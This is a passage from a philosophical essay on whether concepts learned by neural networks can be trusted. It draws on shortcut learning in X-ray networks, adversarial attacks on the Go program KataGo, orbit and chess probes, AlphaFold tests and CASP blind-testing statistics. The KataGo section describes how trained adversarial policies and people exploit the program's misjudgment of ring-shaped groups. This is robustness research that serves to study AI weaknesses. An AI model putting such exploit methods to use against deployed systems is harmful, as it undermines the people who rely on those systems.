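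Unlike the hospital clue, this pattern also worked in new settings, as networks trained on X-rays from one hospital system still identified race in X-rays from others. This fits Boge's worry about networks that succeed by using features nobody can identify, while the pneumonia network is an ordinary Clever Hans. The race pattern might be real anatomy that people can't see, like the bird's feathers. It might also be an artifact that the hospitals share, for example if technicians tend to use different machines or settings for different groups of patients.

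The race pattern could also become a shortcut. If doctors have diagnosed a disease less often in one group because they overlooked it, a network trained on their records could use race to predict the diagnosis, much as the pneumonia network used the hospital. It would do well on tests that used the same records, but it would repeat the doctors' mistakes. Whether to project the pattern depends on what someone wants to predict.

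### Knowing the limits beforehand

Zech and colleagues could have predicted where the hospital clue would fail, because their records listed the source of every X-ray and pneumonia rates differed enormously between sources. Anyone who asked what a network could use instead of the lungs might have thought to check this. The usual held-out test did not reveal the problem because it used new patients from the same hospitals. Testing on a hospital that was left out of training did.

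A feature can be useful within known limits, as magnetism is for dating British pennies. The hospital clue would help someone sort a box of unlabeled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai by how likely they were to show pneumonia. It does harm when people mistake it for a sign of disease and use it at a hospital where it doesn't predict pneumonia.

Anyone with a copy of the network can look for the limits of non-robust features in photographs too, by calculating which small changes will fool it. But this search covers only the kinds of change they think to allow. A network that resists tiny changes to every pixel may still fail on a rotated picture or one taken in fog.

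The limits of the race pattern are harder to find. Gichoya and colleagues tested other hospitals, and the pattern held. If it depends on the settings of the machines, it may fail when hospitals buy new ones. Even if it reflects real anatomy, it may fail in a country where people draw the lines between races differently, because the networks learned to match how American patients describe themselves. Both possibilities are guesses, and nobody can say with confidence which conditions to vary without knowing what the pattern is.

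Researchers can test a feature across hospitals only if someone has recorded which hospital each X-ray came from. If they had received the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays mixed together without source labels, and had not tested the pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana, it would have passed with a score of 0.931, and a hospital in Indiana might have bought it.

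## Does superhuman performance show that the concepts behind it are sound?

The pneumonia network scored well, but nobody claimed that it was better than every doctor. A program that beats all human players seems to deserve more trust. It chooses moves by sorting positions into better and worse, so if its concepts didn't match what matters in the game, it would lose. Since it wins, its concepts must track something real. Most people would probably trust AlphaZero's concept C for this reason, which doesn't depend on how long anyone has used C or how briefly they can state it.

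Researchers have found several systems that perform extremely well but fail badly in certain cases, which weakens the argument that superhuman performance shows the underlying concepts are sound.

### Rings in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups are *alive*, meaning the opponent can't capture them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned from self-play much as AlphaZero did. Its network can compete with professionals even without search.

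Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Their first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, so they blocked that trick and trained another. Training the new attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games in which KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

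The attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group, which the attacker then captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games when it searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

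People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat virtually anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

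In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against one repaired version, but after further training it won 47 percent against the same version with more search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried stronger remedies. They ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the repaired KataGo. They also built a new Go program on a different kind of network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods. New or retrained attackers beat all of these programs often:

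| Program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program on a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

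The rates are an imperfect measure of progress because the researchers put different amounts of computing into each attacker. These attackers all used rings, but another beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games, at a lower level of search, without a ring. It lured KataGo into giving up two stones where the rule against repeating a position kept KataGo from taking one back.

### A rival that nobody constructed

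A group is *K-safe* if KataGo's network treats it as alive. On nearly all the positions in KataGo's training, groups were K-safe when they were alive and not otherwise, but on large rings the two predicates differ. K-safe therefore behaves like a gerrymandered rival of "alive", though it arose in training and was not invented by a philosopher. Its boundary depends on the difference between large rings and other shapes, which was always there in the game, and not on which positions anyone has examined. Self-play seems to have given KataGo little experience of large rings.

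KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging groups that works for groups of ordinary size but fails for larger ones. The new program's losses are evidence that the original design is not the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, a program's only opponent judges positions exactly as it does, so the program is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

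Repairing KataGo was like moving the date in the definition of grue. By the end of each round of repair, the program usually beat every earlier attacker, so its new concept of a safe group matched the correct one on most of the rings it had seen. Then the attacker found a ring with a smaller group inside it, or a longer one, and the two concepts gave different answers again. People see these as minor variations on one trick, and an amateur who understands it can defend against all of them.

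Goodman's preference for old predicates would have led to the right answer about rings, since players have projected "alive" for centuries. But it would also have favored human judgment over KataGo's in ordinary positions, where KataGo is usually right.

The flaw also affects programs that other teams trained. Without further training, the attacker, which can't beat an amateur, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. People who learned the trick have beaten both programs. Several strong programs apparently learned the same wrong concept, probably because they were trained in the same way. Shared quirks like this limit what we can conclude from agreement between machines.

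Such a weakness can be invisible in a program's win rate, which is an average over the games actually played. Suppose a program loses whenever a ring appears and wins 99 percent of its other games. If a ring appears in one game out of 10,000, its overall win rate is 98.99 percent instead of 99, a difference nobody would notice. But an opponent who can produce a ring at will would beat it every time.

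### Orbits without forces

Even in predicting a planet's path, where no opponent can create awkward positions, a system can succeed with concepts that are no use for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. The researchers had generated all the data with Newton's laws and wanted to know whether the network had found them.

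They call their test an *inductive bias probe*. It works because a learner's preferences for some generalizations over others show most clearly when the learner has very little data. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the *state*, meaning the quantities that matter according to the theory. For Newton's mechanics, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent a hundred small tasks, each with a hundred examples, in which the right answer depends only on the state.
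3. Train a separate copy of the network briefly on each task, and record its answers for new cases.
4. Check whether cases in similar states get similar answers across the tasks, and cases in different states get different ones.

The orbit network did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further on a sample of true forces between planets and their suns and had it predict others. They then used software to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When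 they ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

The odd formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that it computes the cosine of a cosine. A formula search has to return some formula, even if the predictions follow no simple rule. Orbits alone don't fully determine force, because a light planet and a heavier one follow practically the same path around a much larger sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from every test system, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and that network did no better.

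They also ran the probe on the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict the next move nearly always chose a legal one, but they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Grouping boards this way is enough for the task they were trained on, but it drops information that other questions need. The training did partly carry over to another task. When one of these networks learned to tell whether black or white had more pieces, it reached 95.6 percent accuracy, against 75.4 percent for the same design without the earlier training.

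### Ellipses or forces

Whether a network finds Newton's concept can depend on how its designers set it up. The orbit network never received coordinates as numbers. It received one of 7,000 labels for each coordinate, and nothing in its design marked neighboring labels as neighboring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave a network plain numbers, with random noise added during training so that it would learn to correct small errors. They used a simpler set of orbits and varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tried to read physical quantities off its internal representations with a weighted sum, and measured the fit, where 1 is perfect:

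| Past positions available | Fit for force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a hundred positions, the network seems to have done roughly what Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century, fitting an ellipse to the path and continuing the curve. Given two, it seems to have calculated the force. A good fit shows only that a quantity can be read off the network, which may not use it. A network given two positions can also do little except calculate how far the sun's pull bends the path, so the designers deserve much of the credit for the result.

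The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that used force. Selecting by performance would have kept the ellipses and discarded force, even though force also explains tides, the paths of cannonballs and the orbits of planets with two suns.

### Shuffled chess and ruined pockets

Another way to test a system's concepts is to change the setting and keep the rules. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorized openings are useless. Researchers have mostly run this test on networks that play without search and are weaker than AlphaZero, so it bears on AlphaZero's concepts only indirectly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a small network was rated 2054 in fast games of ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960. The website where it played rates the two games separately, so the gap is a rough measure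 of how much worse it plays Chess960.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger network on more than 500 million positions, each labeled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. On Chess960 starting positions, 96 percent of its moves were legal and 23 percent matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 100 and 56 percent on ordinary test positions. The fall from 56 to 23 percent overstates the decline in play, because a starting position offers about 20 legal moves, many of them about equally good. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 89 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for random legal moves.

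Mészáros and colleagues also made boards with as many as fifteen white knights. On these, 90 percent of the network's moves were legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's. What the network learned about how pieces move evidently generalizes much further than what it learned about which moves are good. Concepts in the same system can therefore generalize to very different extents, and the system's rating doesn't measure those differences.

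In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six human ideas inside a network of the same size. They fitted simple detectors to ordinary positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labeled. With the best method, accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) and from 77 to 73 percent for control of the center. They report drops of 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns, but their detailed results show drops of between 1 and 12 percentage points. Part of the drop may also come from the detectors, since they were fitted only to ordinary positions.

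The results for proteins are more worrying, because people use the predictions to design drugs. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs predict how a protein and a small molecule, or *ligand*, fit together, and AlphaFold 3 beat older physics-based methods on a standard test. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and replaced every amino acid in the pocket that holds it. When they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, they removed nearly everything that held the ATP, but all four programs still put the ATP in the pocket. When they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should have filled the pocket, two programs still left the ATP entirely inside, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

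Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets in a set of 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. When it had placed the ligand correctly in the original pocket, it kept the same position more than half the time under every type of alteration. However, they based their expectations on chemical principles rather than measurements of the altered proteins, and the program has to place the ligand somewhere. It also responded to some changes, gradually moving a sugar out of its pocket when they added groups of atoms that made the sugar unsuited to it.

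The programs seem to have learned roughly where ligands of a given sort sit in proteins of a given family. In nature, that is nearly always where the forces between the atoms hold the ligand. The training data rarely include cases where the learned position and the physical one differ, because biologists can record the structure of a bound pair only if the pair binds. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a similar problem in protein structure prediction, where the predicted shape can fail to change when researchers change the sequence. It also stresses that AlphaFold 3 is remarkably accurate for stable natural proteins. The problem arises when people use it to judge the effects of mutations or to design new proteins.

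### Human concepts fail too

A defender of machine concepts could say that this is also true of people. Kepler's ellipses are slightly wrong for every real planet, because the planets pull on one another, and Newton's law gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. Physicists still use both. People misjudge ordinary Go positions, which is why they lose to KataGo.

The defender is right that a concept can be sound and still fail somewhere, since otherwise hardly any concept would qualify. In practice, though, physicists know where Newton's law fails and can calculate how large the error will be. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed above 99 percent until the ring was almost lost, so nothing in its output marked the limit. However, physicists took more than two centuries to find the limits of Newton's law, and KataGo was only about three years old when Wang and colleagues found the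 rings. People also repair their concepts more easily. A short explanation is enough to warn a beginner about rings, while KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring even after training on many old ones.

A player who knows about the rings can now do better than either KataGo or human tradition alone by following KataGo in all other positions. KataGo may have other blind spots, though, and the player would have no warning of them.

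### What winning does establish

Performance is strong evidence about situations like the ones that produced it. By the same arithmetic as for C's imagined run of ten thousand correct positions, a program that has won 300 games in a row probably has no weakness that would lose it one game in a hundred or more. This conclusion doesn't extend to games against an opponent who is looking for a weakness, and it doesn't extend to other tasks, as the orbit network's force predictions show.

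Continued success counts against C*, just as training counted against rivals that reversed during training. But this supports C only if the program's success depends on C. Wins result from the whole system, and search can make up for a bad concept, as longer search partly did for KataGo. A program could win for years with a slightly harmful concept if its other parts compensated.

Schut and colleagues' teachability test is better evidence for particular concepts than AlphaZero's victories, because it tested each concept separately. But it scored students by how well their moves matched AlphaZero's, so if AlphaZero has a blind spot like KataGo's, a student that fully learned it would have received a perfect score.

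## What does a blind prediction test establish?

In the chess study, the student programs were judged against AlphaZero's own moves, but scientists can often check predictions against nature. In a *blind prediction test*, entrants fix their predictions before they can know the outcomes, and someone else then compares the two. A concept that nobody has used before can pass such a test as easily as an old one, so the test is a promising substitute for a record of past use.

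### How CASP works

Laboratories can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply, but working out its three-dimensional shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest biologists have run every two years since 1994, takes advantage of this delay. Laboratories tell the organizers about structures they have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. The organizers release the sequences, and entrants typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Under the rules of the latest round (CASP, 2026), assessors can't compete in the parts they judge, and the organizers publish all predictions and scores.

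*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains the main score, GDT_TS. Each amino acid has a central carbon atom, and a program calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of a small atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If they are 50, 75, 95 and 100, the score is 80.

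The original AlphaFold won the 2018 contest, the first in which entrants got the overall fold of most proteins right. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020, which means its predictions matched experimental results about as closely as two experiments on the same protein tend to match each other. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best of the other entries scored below 60.

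Entrants compete under group numbers, and that summer the assessors did not know that group 427 was the AlphaFold2 team. One of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group had either nearly solved the problem or "cheated somehow". A laboratory then offered a protein whose structure it had failed for years to work out from its X-ray data, so nobody had an answer to leak. The laboratory solved the structure by using AlphaFold2's prediction as a starting point for interpreting the data. This still tested the prediction, because the data would not have fitted a badly wrong starting point. AlphaFold2 scored about 80 on this protein, against about 55 for the next best groups.

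### The latest rounds

The 2024 round had 101 targets and more than 128,000 submissions. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, give an overview of the results, which depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Shapes of single proteins | Almost unchanged since 2022, and probably as close to experiment as measurement error allows |
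| Complexes of several proteins | Average score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between them |
| Position of a small molecule in a protein | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, with many large misses |
| Strength of binding | Poor, even for entrants who were given the experimental structures |
| Shapes of RNA molecules | Deep learning no better than older methods, and nearly all entries poor without a similar known structure |

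For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants missed no folds. For complexes, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30 percent of the targets as very hard, many of them antibodies bound to antigens, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. The best entry on binding strength had a rank correlation of 0.42, so it ordered about 71 percent of pairs of molecules correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

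For 2026 the organizers concentrated on these weak areas. In late November, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several tasks, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. The report gives rankings but no accuracies, so it doesn't show whether anyone's predictions have come closer to the experimental results on the tasks where everyone did badly in 2024.

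### Predicting and fitting

AlphaFold2 learned from well over a hundred thousand known protein structures, but its predictions of fewer than a hundred new ones convinced people. This is reasonable if the system could have fitted the known structures without learning anything general.

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober examined the issue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). Any set of measurements mixes real regularities with accidents, and a flexible enough rule will fit both. This is *overfitting*. Suppose a scientist takes ten measurements and fits a rule with k adjustable numbers to them. If the rule is of a simple additive kind and can express the truth, and each measurement has a random error with variance 1, its average squared error will be

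1 − k/10 on the measurements used, and 1 + k/10 on a fresh set taken under the same conditions

| Adjustable numbers | Error on the measurements used | Error on fresh measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 |

A rule is overfitted when it fits the old data so closely that it predicts new data worse. Hitchcock and Sober compare a scientist who fits a theory to all the data with one who fits a theory to some of the data and then successfully predicts the rest. The second scientist's success matters only as evidence that the theory is not overfitted. If we could inspect both theories and see that neither was overfitted, the successful prediction would add nothing, and we might prefer the first theory because it draws on more data.

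Inspecting a neural network doesn't easily show whether it has overfit its data, and counting its weights is a poor guide. Its performance on new cases is therefore the best evidence available, and successful prediction matters more for a network than for a theory that fits on a page.

According to Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, a claim passes a *severe test* if the result agrees with it and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. Whether the data came before or after the claim doesn't matter in itself. In one of her examples, a teacher calculates the average exam score of a class. The teacher's claim about the average is built entirely from the data, but it is well supported because this procedure would not have produced a badly wrong average. By contrast, C*, the gerrymandered rival of AlphaZero's concept C, would have matched the ten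 thousand examined positions whatever C was like, so its perfect fit does not test it.

A blind test can also fail to be severe. Someone who predicts each morning that Denmark will have no major earthquake that day will be right almost every time without showing any understanding of earthquakes. In CASP, we can use the other entrants' scores to judge how hard a protein was to predict. A score of 80 is impressive if the next best groups got 55.

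### One hundred cases without a failure

The size of the test determines how much it can show. Suppose a rule has an error rate of p in some population, and someone tests it on 100 cases drawn at random. The chance that it gets all of them right is

(1 − p)^100

This is 5 percent when p is about 0.03. A rule with a higher error rate than that would have a clean run less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most about 3 percent. (The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a correct limit. It is not the probability that this particular rule is good, which also depends on how plausible the rule was beforehand.) The same reasoning gives limits for other results:

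| Cases tested | Failures | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

For a run with no wrong predictions, 3 divided by the number of cases is a good approximation unless there are very few cases.

The calculation uses only the number of cases and the number of failures, so it doesn't matter what concept the rule uses, whether anyone has a word for it, or how many bits it takes to state. Thorn and Schurz (2024) confirmed this with simulations in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*. They gave a property G to a random subset of 10,000 objects, so the objects with G had nothing else in common. Then they drew a random sample of 100 and compared the share with G in the sample to the share in the whole population. Over a million runs, the average gap was just under 4 percentage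 points when half of the objects had G, and smaller for any other share.

They then tried a grue-like variant of G, called G*, which applies to an object if it is in the sample and has G, or is outside the sample and lacks G. If every object has G, everything in the sample is G* but only 1 percent of the population is, a gap of 99 points.

The difference is that the sample helps determine which objects are G*, but not which are G. For generalization to be reliable, Thorn and Schurz therefore require random sampling and *domain stability*, which means that drawing an object does not change it except by making it a member of the sample. A biologist who stresses cells by collecting them violates domain stability, because the cells in the sample then differ from those left in the body.

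A grue speaker could claim that drawing an emerald changes its color but not its grueness. Thorn and Schurz answer that green is an *intrinsic* property, one that depends only on the object and its parts, and that whether a property is intrinsic is a matter of fact rather than vocabulary. They rely on common sense and science for the claim that green is intrinsic, and they say they are not trying to answer a skeptic about induction. That seems reasonable for most purposes, but the guarantee then depends on earlier generalizations.

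### Committing to a rule in advance

Intrinsic properties can be gerrymandered too. If every squirrel has a unique mass, anyone can list the masses of the squirrels in a sample and define a predicate that applies to those masses and to whatever else they like. This predicate is intrinsic because it depends only on the squirrel. Thorn and Schurz exclude it with a further rule, which is roughly that people should not project a predicate if their only reason for applying it to the sampled cases depends on a description they know fits the sample far better than it fits the rest of the population.

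This rule can be too strict. They discuss a device that takes any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and outputs 0 or 1. Someone draws 1,000 inputs at random, and a function f matches the output every time. Another function, f*, agrees with f on those 1,000 inputs and gives the opposite answer to f on all others. To know that the device agreed with f, a person has to know the input, and the list of inputs picks out exactly the sample. The rule therefore excludes both f and f*, unless there is independent reason to expect one of them. Chess positions are like these inputs, since anyone who can say whether a position is C can also say which position it is. The rule would therefore seem to exclude both C and C*.

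A blind test can distinguish f from f*, just as drawing positions at random did for C and C*. A researcher can write down f before the inputs are drawn, but can define f* only afterwards. Someone could by chance have chosen a function that is wrong nearly everywhere except on the inputs later drawn, but that is extremely unlikely.

The choice of categories still makes some difference when samples are small. Thorn and Schurz generated populations of a million objects, each with four measurable qualities, which clustered around eight prototypes. They divided the objects into eight categories in two ways, either by cutting the range of the first quality into eight equal slices or by grouping the sampled objects by overall similarity. In small samples, the share of objects in each category was closer to its share in the population when the categories were based on similarity. The advantage was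 slight and faded as the samples grew.

This is modest support for natural categories, but it concerns how common each category is. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar kind of cell usually wants to know whether the next cell of that kind will behave like the first. The hierarchical model of marbles in bags bears more directly on that question.

### The storms that were left out

A random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from, and CASP's targets aren't even a random sample of proteins. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that a typical CASP target is harder to predict than a structure picked at random from the public database, which suggests that the contest understates how well programs do on ordinary proteins. But CASP can only use proteins whose structures a laboratory can determine. A program that is right about all proteins would therefore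 get the same score in every round as one that is right only about the proteins laboratories can handle.

Researchers rarely see how a system performs outside the population it learned from, but they can create that situation by leaving cases out of training. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version of FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast from records of past weather, on all the data from 1979 to 2015. They trained another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 kilometers an hour). They then tested both versions on storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category (at least 252 kilometers an hour).

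The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the version trained without strong cyclones typically predicted storms of about Category 2 when the real ones were Category 5. In effect, it had learned the rule that cyclones stop strengthening at about the strength of the strongest ones in its training data. This rule fits every storm in that data as well as the correct one does, much as KataGo's concept of a safe group was right about ordinary groups.

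The ordinary test failed to separate the two versions because the strongest storms cover very little of the globe and occur on few days. A test can also miss errors on rare cases that do belong to the population. A clean run of 100 random cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 3 percent, and all the errors could be on one kind of case. If strong storms made up 2 percent of the cases, a model that got every one of them wrong would still have a clean run 13 percent of the time. A forecaster who cares about strong storms needs a separate sample of them, and 100 correct predictions there would support the 3 percent limit for strong storms.

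Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the network on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and these versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region. The network could apply what it learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it could not apply what it learned about weak storms to strong ones. Nobody could have inferred this from the accuracy figures, and it would be risky to assume the same pattern holds for floods or heat waves, where the physics is different.

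The test storms were all over before the experiment, so nobody made a forecast in the everyday sense. The test was still informative because the networks had not learned from those storms. A real forecast is safer in one respect, because researchers who know the outcomes can unintentionally adjust their methods until the results look right.

### Leaks, winners and unreported failures

Entrants can get answers indirectly, because a protein that is new to the test may have a close relative that has been in the public database for years. Suppose 40 of 100 test proteins have such relatives, and a program gets all 40 right but only half of the other 60. It scores 70 percent, but a laboratory with an unfamiliar protein should expect only a 50 percent chance of a correct prediction. In the 2024 round of CASP, most small-molecule targets came from drug companies refining compounds for well-known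 proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that similar fragments were often already in the database, and they cite a separate study in which performance fell sharply on new kinds of complex.

A test also loses its value if people use it repeatedly. Developers who keep the changes that raise their score are gradually fitting their systems to the test, even if they never see an answer. CASP avoids this by using new proteins in each round.

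AIntibody, another blind contest, tests designs instead of predictions. Aureka (2026), the company that won its first task, describes the results, published in *Nature Biotechnology* that August. Teams had 14 days to improve an antibody against the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells, and each could submit up to ten sequences. The organizers made the antibodies themselves and measured them under identical conditions. Across three tasks, they tested 511 antibodies from 29 organizations. The best one in the first task bound about 2,000 times as tightly as the original antibody.

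Aureka argues that the large amount of public data about the target made it demanding, because a model could stand out only by learning the rules of binding, not by memorizing examples. But the data could equally have helped a model that was good at reusing known antibodies. The contest also covered only one small region of one virus, so it provides little evidence about antibodies against anything else. The best of several hundred measurements tends to be partly lucky, so a second measurement of the winner would probably be slightly lower.

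Luck matters more as the number of entrants grows. If 270 people guess at random on a test of twenty yes-or-no questions, each has only a 2 percent chance of getting fifteen or more right, but there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of them will. The correction for this is the one Valiant's theory applies to a list of possible rules. If a single entrant gets all of 100 cases right, the upper limit on its error rate is 3 percent, but the limit rises to about 8 percent if we pick that entrant out of 270 for its perfect score.

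Inductive (2026) announced in November that it had beaten more than 270 participants in predicting how strongly 750 compounds block four human enzymes that break down drugs. Luck matters much less with 750 compounds than with twenty questions, and the company had also won three earlier contests in the series. The announcement gives the ranking but not the size of the errors, which a chemist needs to decide whether to skip a laboratory test, because even the top-ranked predictions may be poor.

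Companies also choose which results to announce. If a developer enters twenty tests and has a 5 percent chance of passing each by luck, the chance of at least one pass is 64 percent. Readers who hear only about the pass would misjudge the system. CASP publishes failures along with successes, which is a large part of why its results are so informative.

A subtler version of the same mistake is to look only at the best prediction for each target. For almost every small molecule in the 2024 round, at least one group submitted an accurate position, while most individual methods had many bad misses. The best predictions look excellent when taken together, but nobody could have picked them out before seeing the answers.

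CASP tests this kind of judgment separately. In 2024 entrants received about 8,040 models for each of many targets and had to choose the most accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates picked single-protein models that were typically only 0.02 worse than the best available, while the best independent methods picked models about 0.05 worse. This is reassuring for anyone who uses AlphaFold2 on similar proteins, and it contrasts with KataGo's confidence about rings of stones it was about to lose. But the confidence estimates were tested on the same kinds of protein as the predictions, so both might be wrong on unfamiliar kinds.

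### A system's outputs and its concepts

CASP scores whole predictions. Boge notes that AlphaFold2 combines the evolutionary history of proteins, known physical forces and geometric constraints. A high score is evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't show how much any one concept inside the network contributed. If a bad concept spoiled only one prediction in a thousand, a test of 100 cases would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

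Researchers can also test a concept C blind. They would define in advance which positions count as C and record the prediction that these positions favor White. Then they would draw new C positions at random and use a stronger program, or a complete calculation where one exists, to determine who is winning. If the prediction held in all of a hundred positions, that would limit its error rate to about 3 percent among positions of the kind they sampled, however odd C looked to a chess player. C would then be useful to people even if AlphaZero never relied on it.

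## Can interventions show that a machine's concept picks out something real?

A feature can pass a blind test without affecting what it predicts. The metal markers on Mount Sinai's X-rays helped a network predict pneumonia in patients it had never seen, but changing the marker on an image would not change whether the patient had pneumonia. To find out whether a feature is a cause, someone has to change it and see what else changes. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) went further and argued that the best reason to believe a thing exists is that we can use it to change other things.

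### Spraying electrons

Hacking's best-known example is an experiment that looked for free quarks, particles whose charge is a fraction of an electron's. Physicists suspended a small superconducting ball of niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its electric charge. If the charge went from negative to positive at zero, the ball held only whole charges, but if it did so at a third of an electron's charge, there was a free quark on the ball. A physicist told Hacking that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise its charge or electrons to lower it. The blog Oddly Influenced (2025) quotes Hacking's conclusion that "if you can spray them then they are real".

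The physicists were using electrons to look for something else that they were unsure of, and Hacking thinks this use is a better reason to believe in electrons than any theory of what an electron is. *Reinventing Certainty* describes him as a realist only about unobservable things that seem durable enough to survive most changes of theory.

This could help with the problem Hatef ran into, that the usual argument for the reality of scientific kinds (the success of science would otherwise be a miracle) may itself rest on induction. The miracle argument is an inference to the best explanation, and according to the philosopher David Resnik, Hacking's realism needs neither that kind of inference nor true theories. But it isn't obvious what Hacking's argument is. *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* (Miller 2016) sets out five readings, including the miracle argument and the reading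 that Hacking gives no argument at all.

Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, thinks the position is coherent, but only if "real" is used in the modest sense that applies to ordinary objects like hammers. That sense is enough for projection. A chemist can ask whether the next sample will behave like the last one without settling whether the feature they share is part of the ultimate makeup of the universe.

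### What Priestley put into the lead

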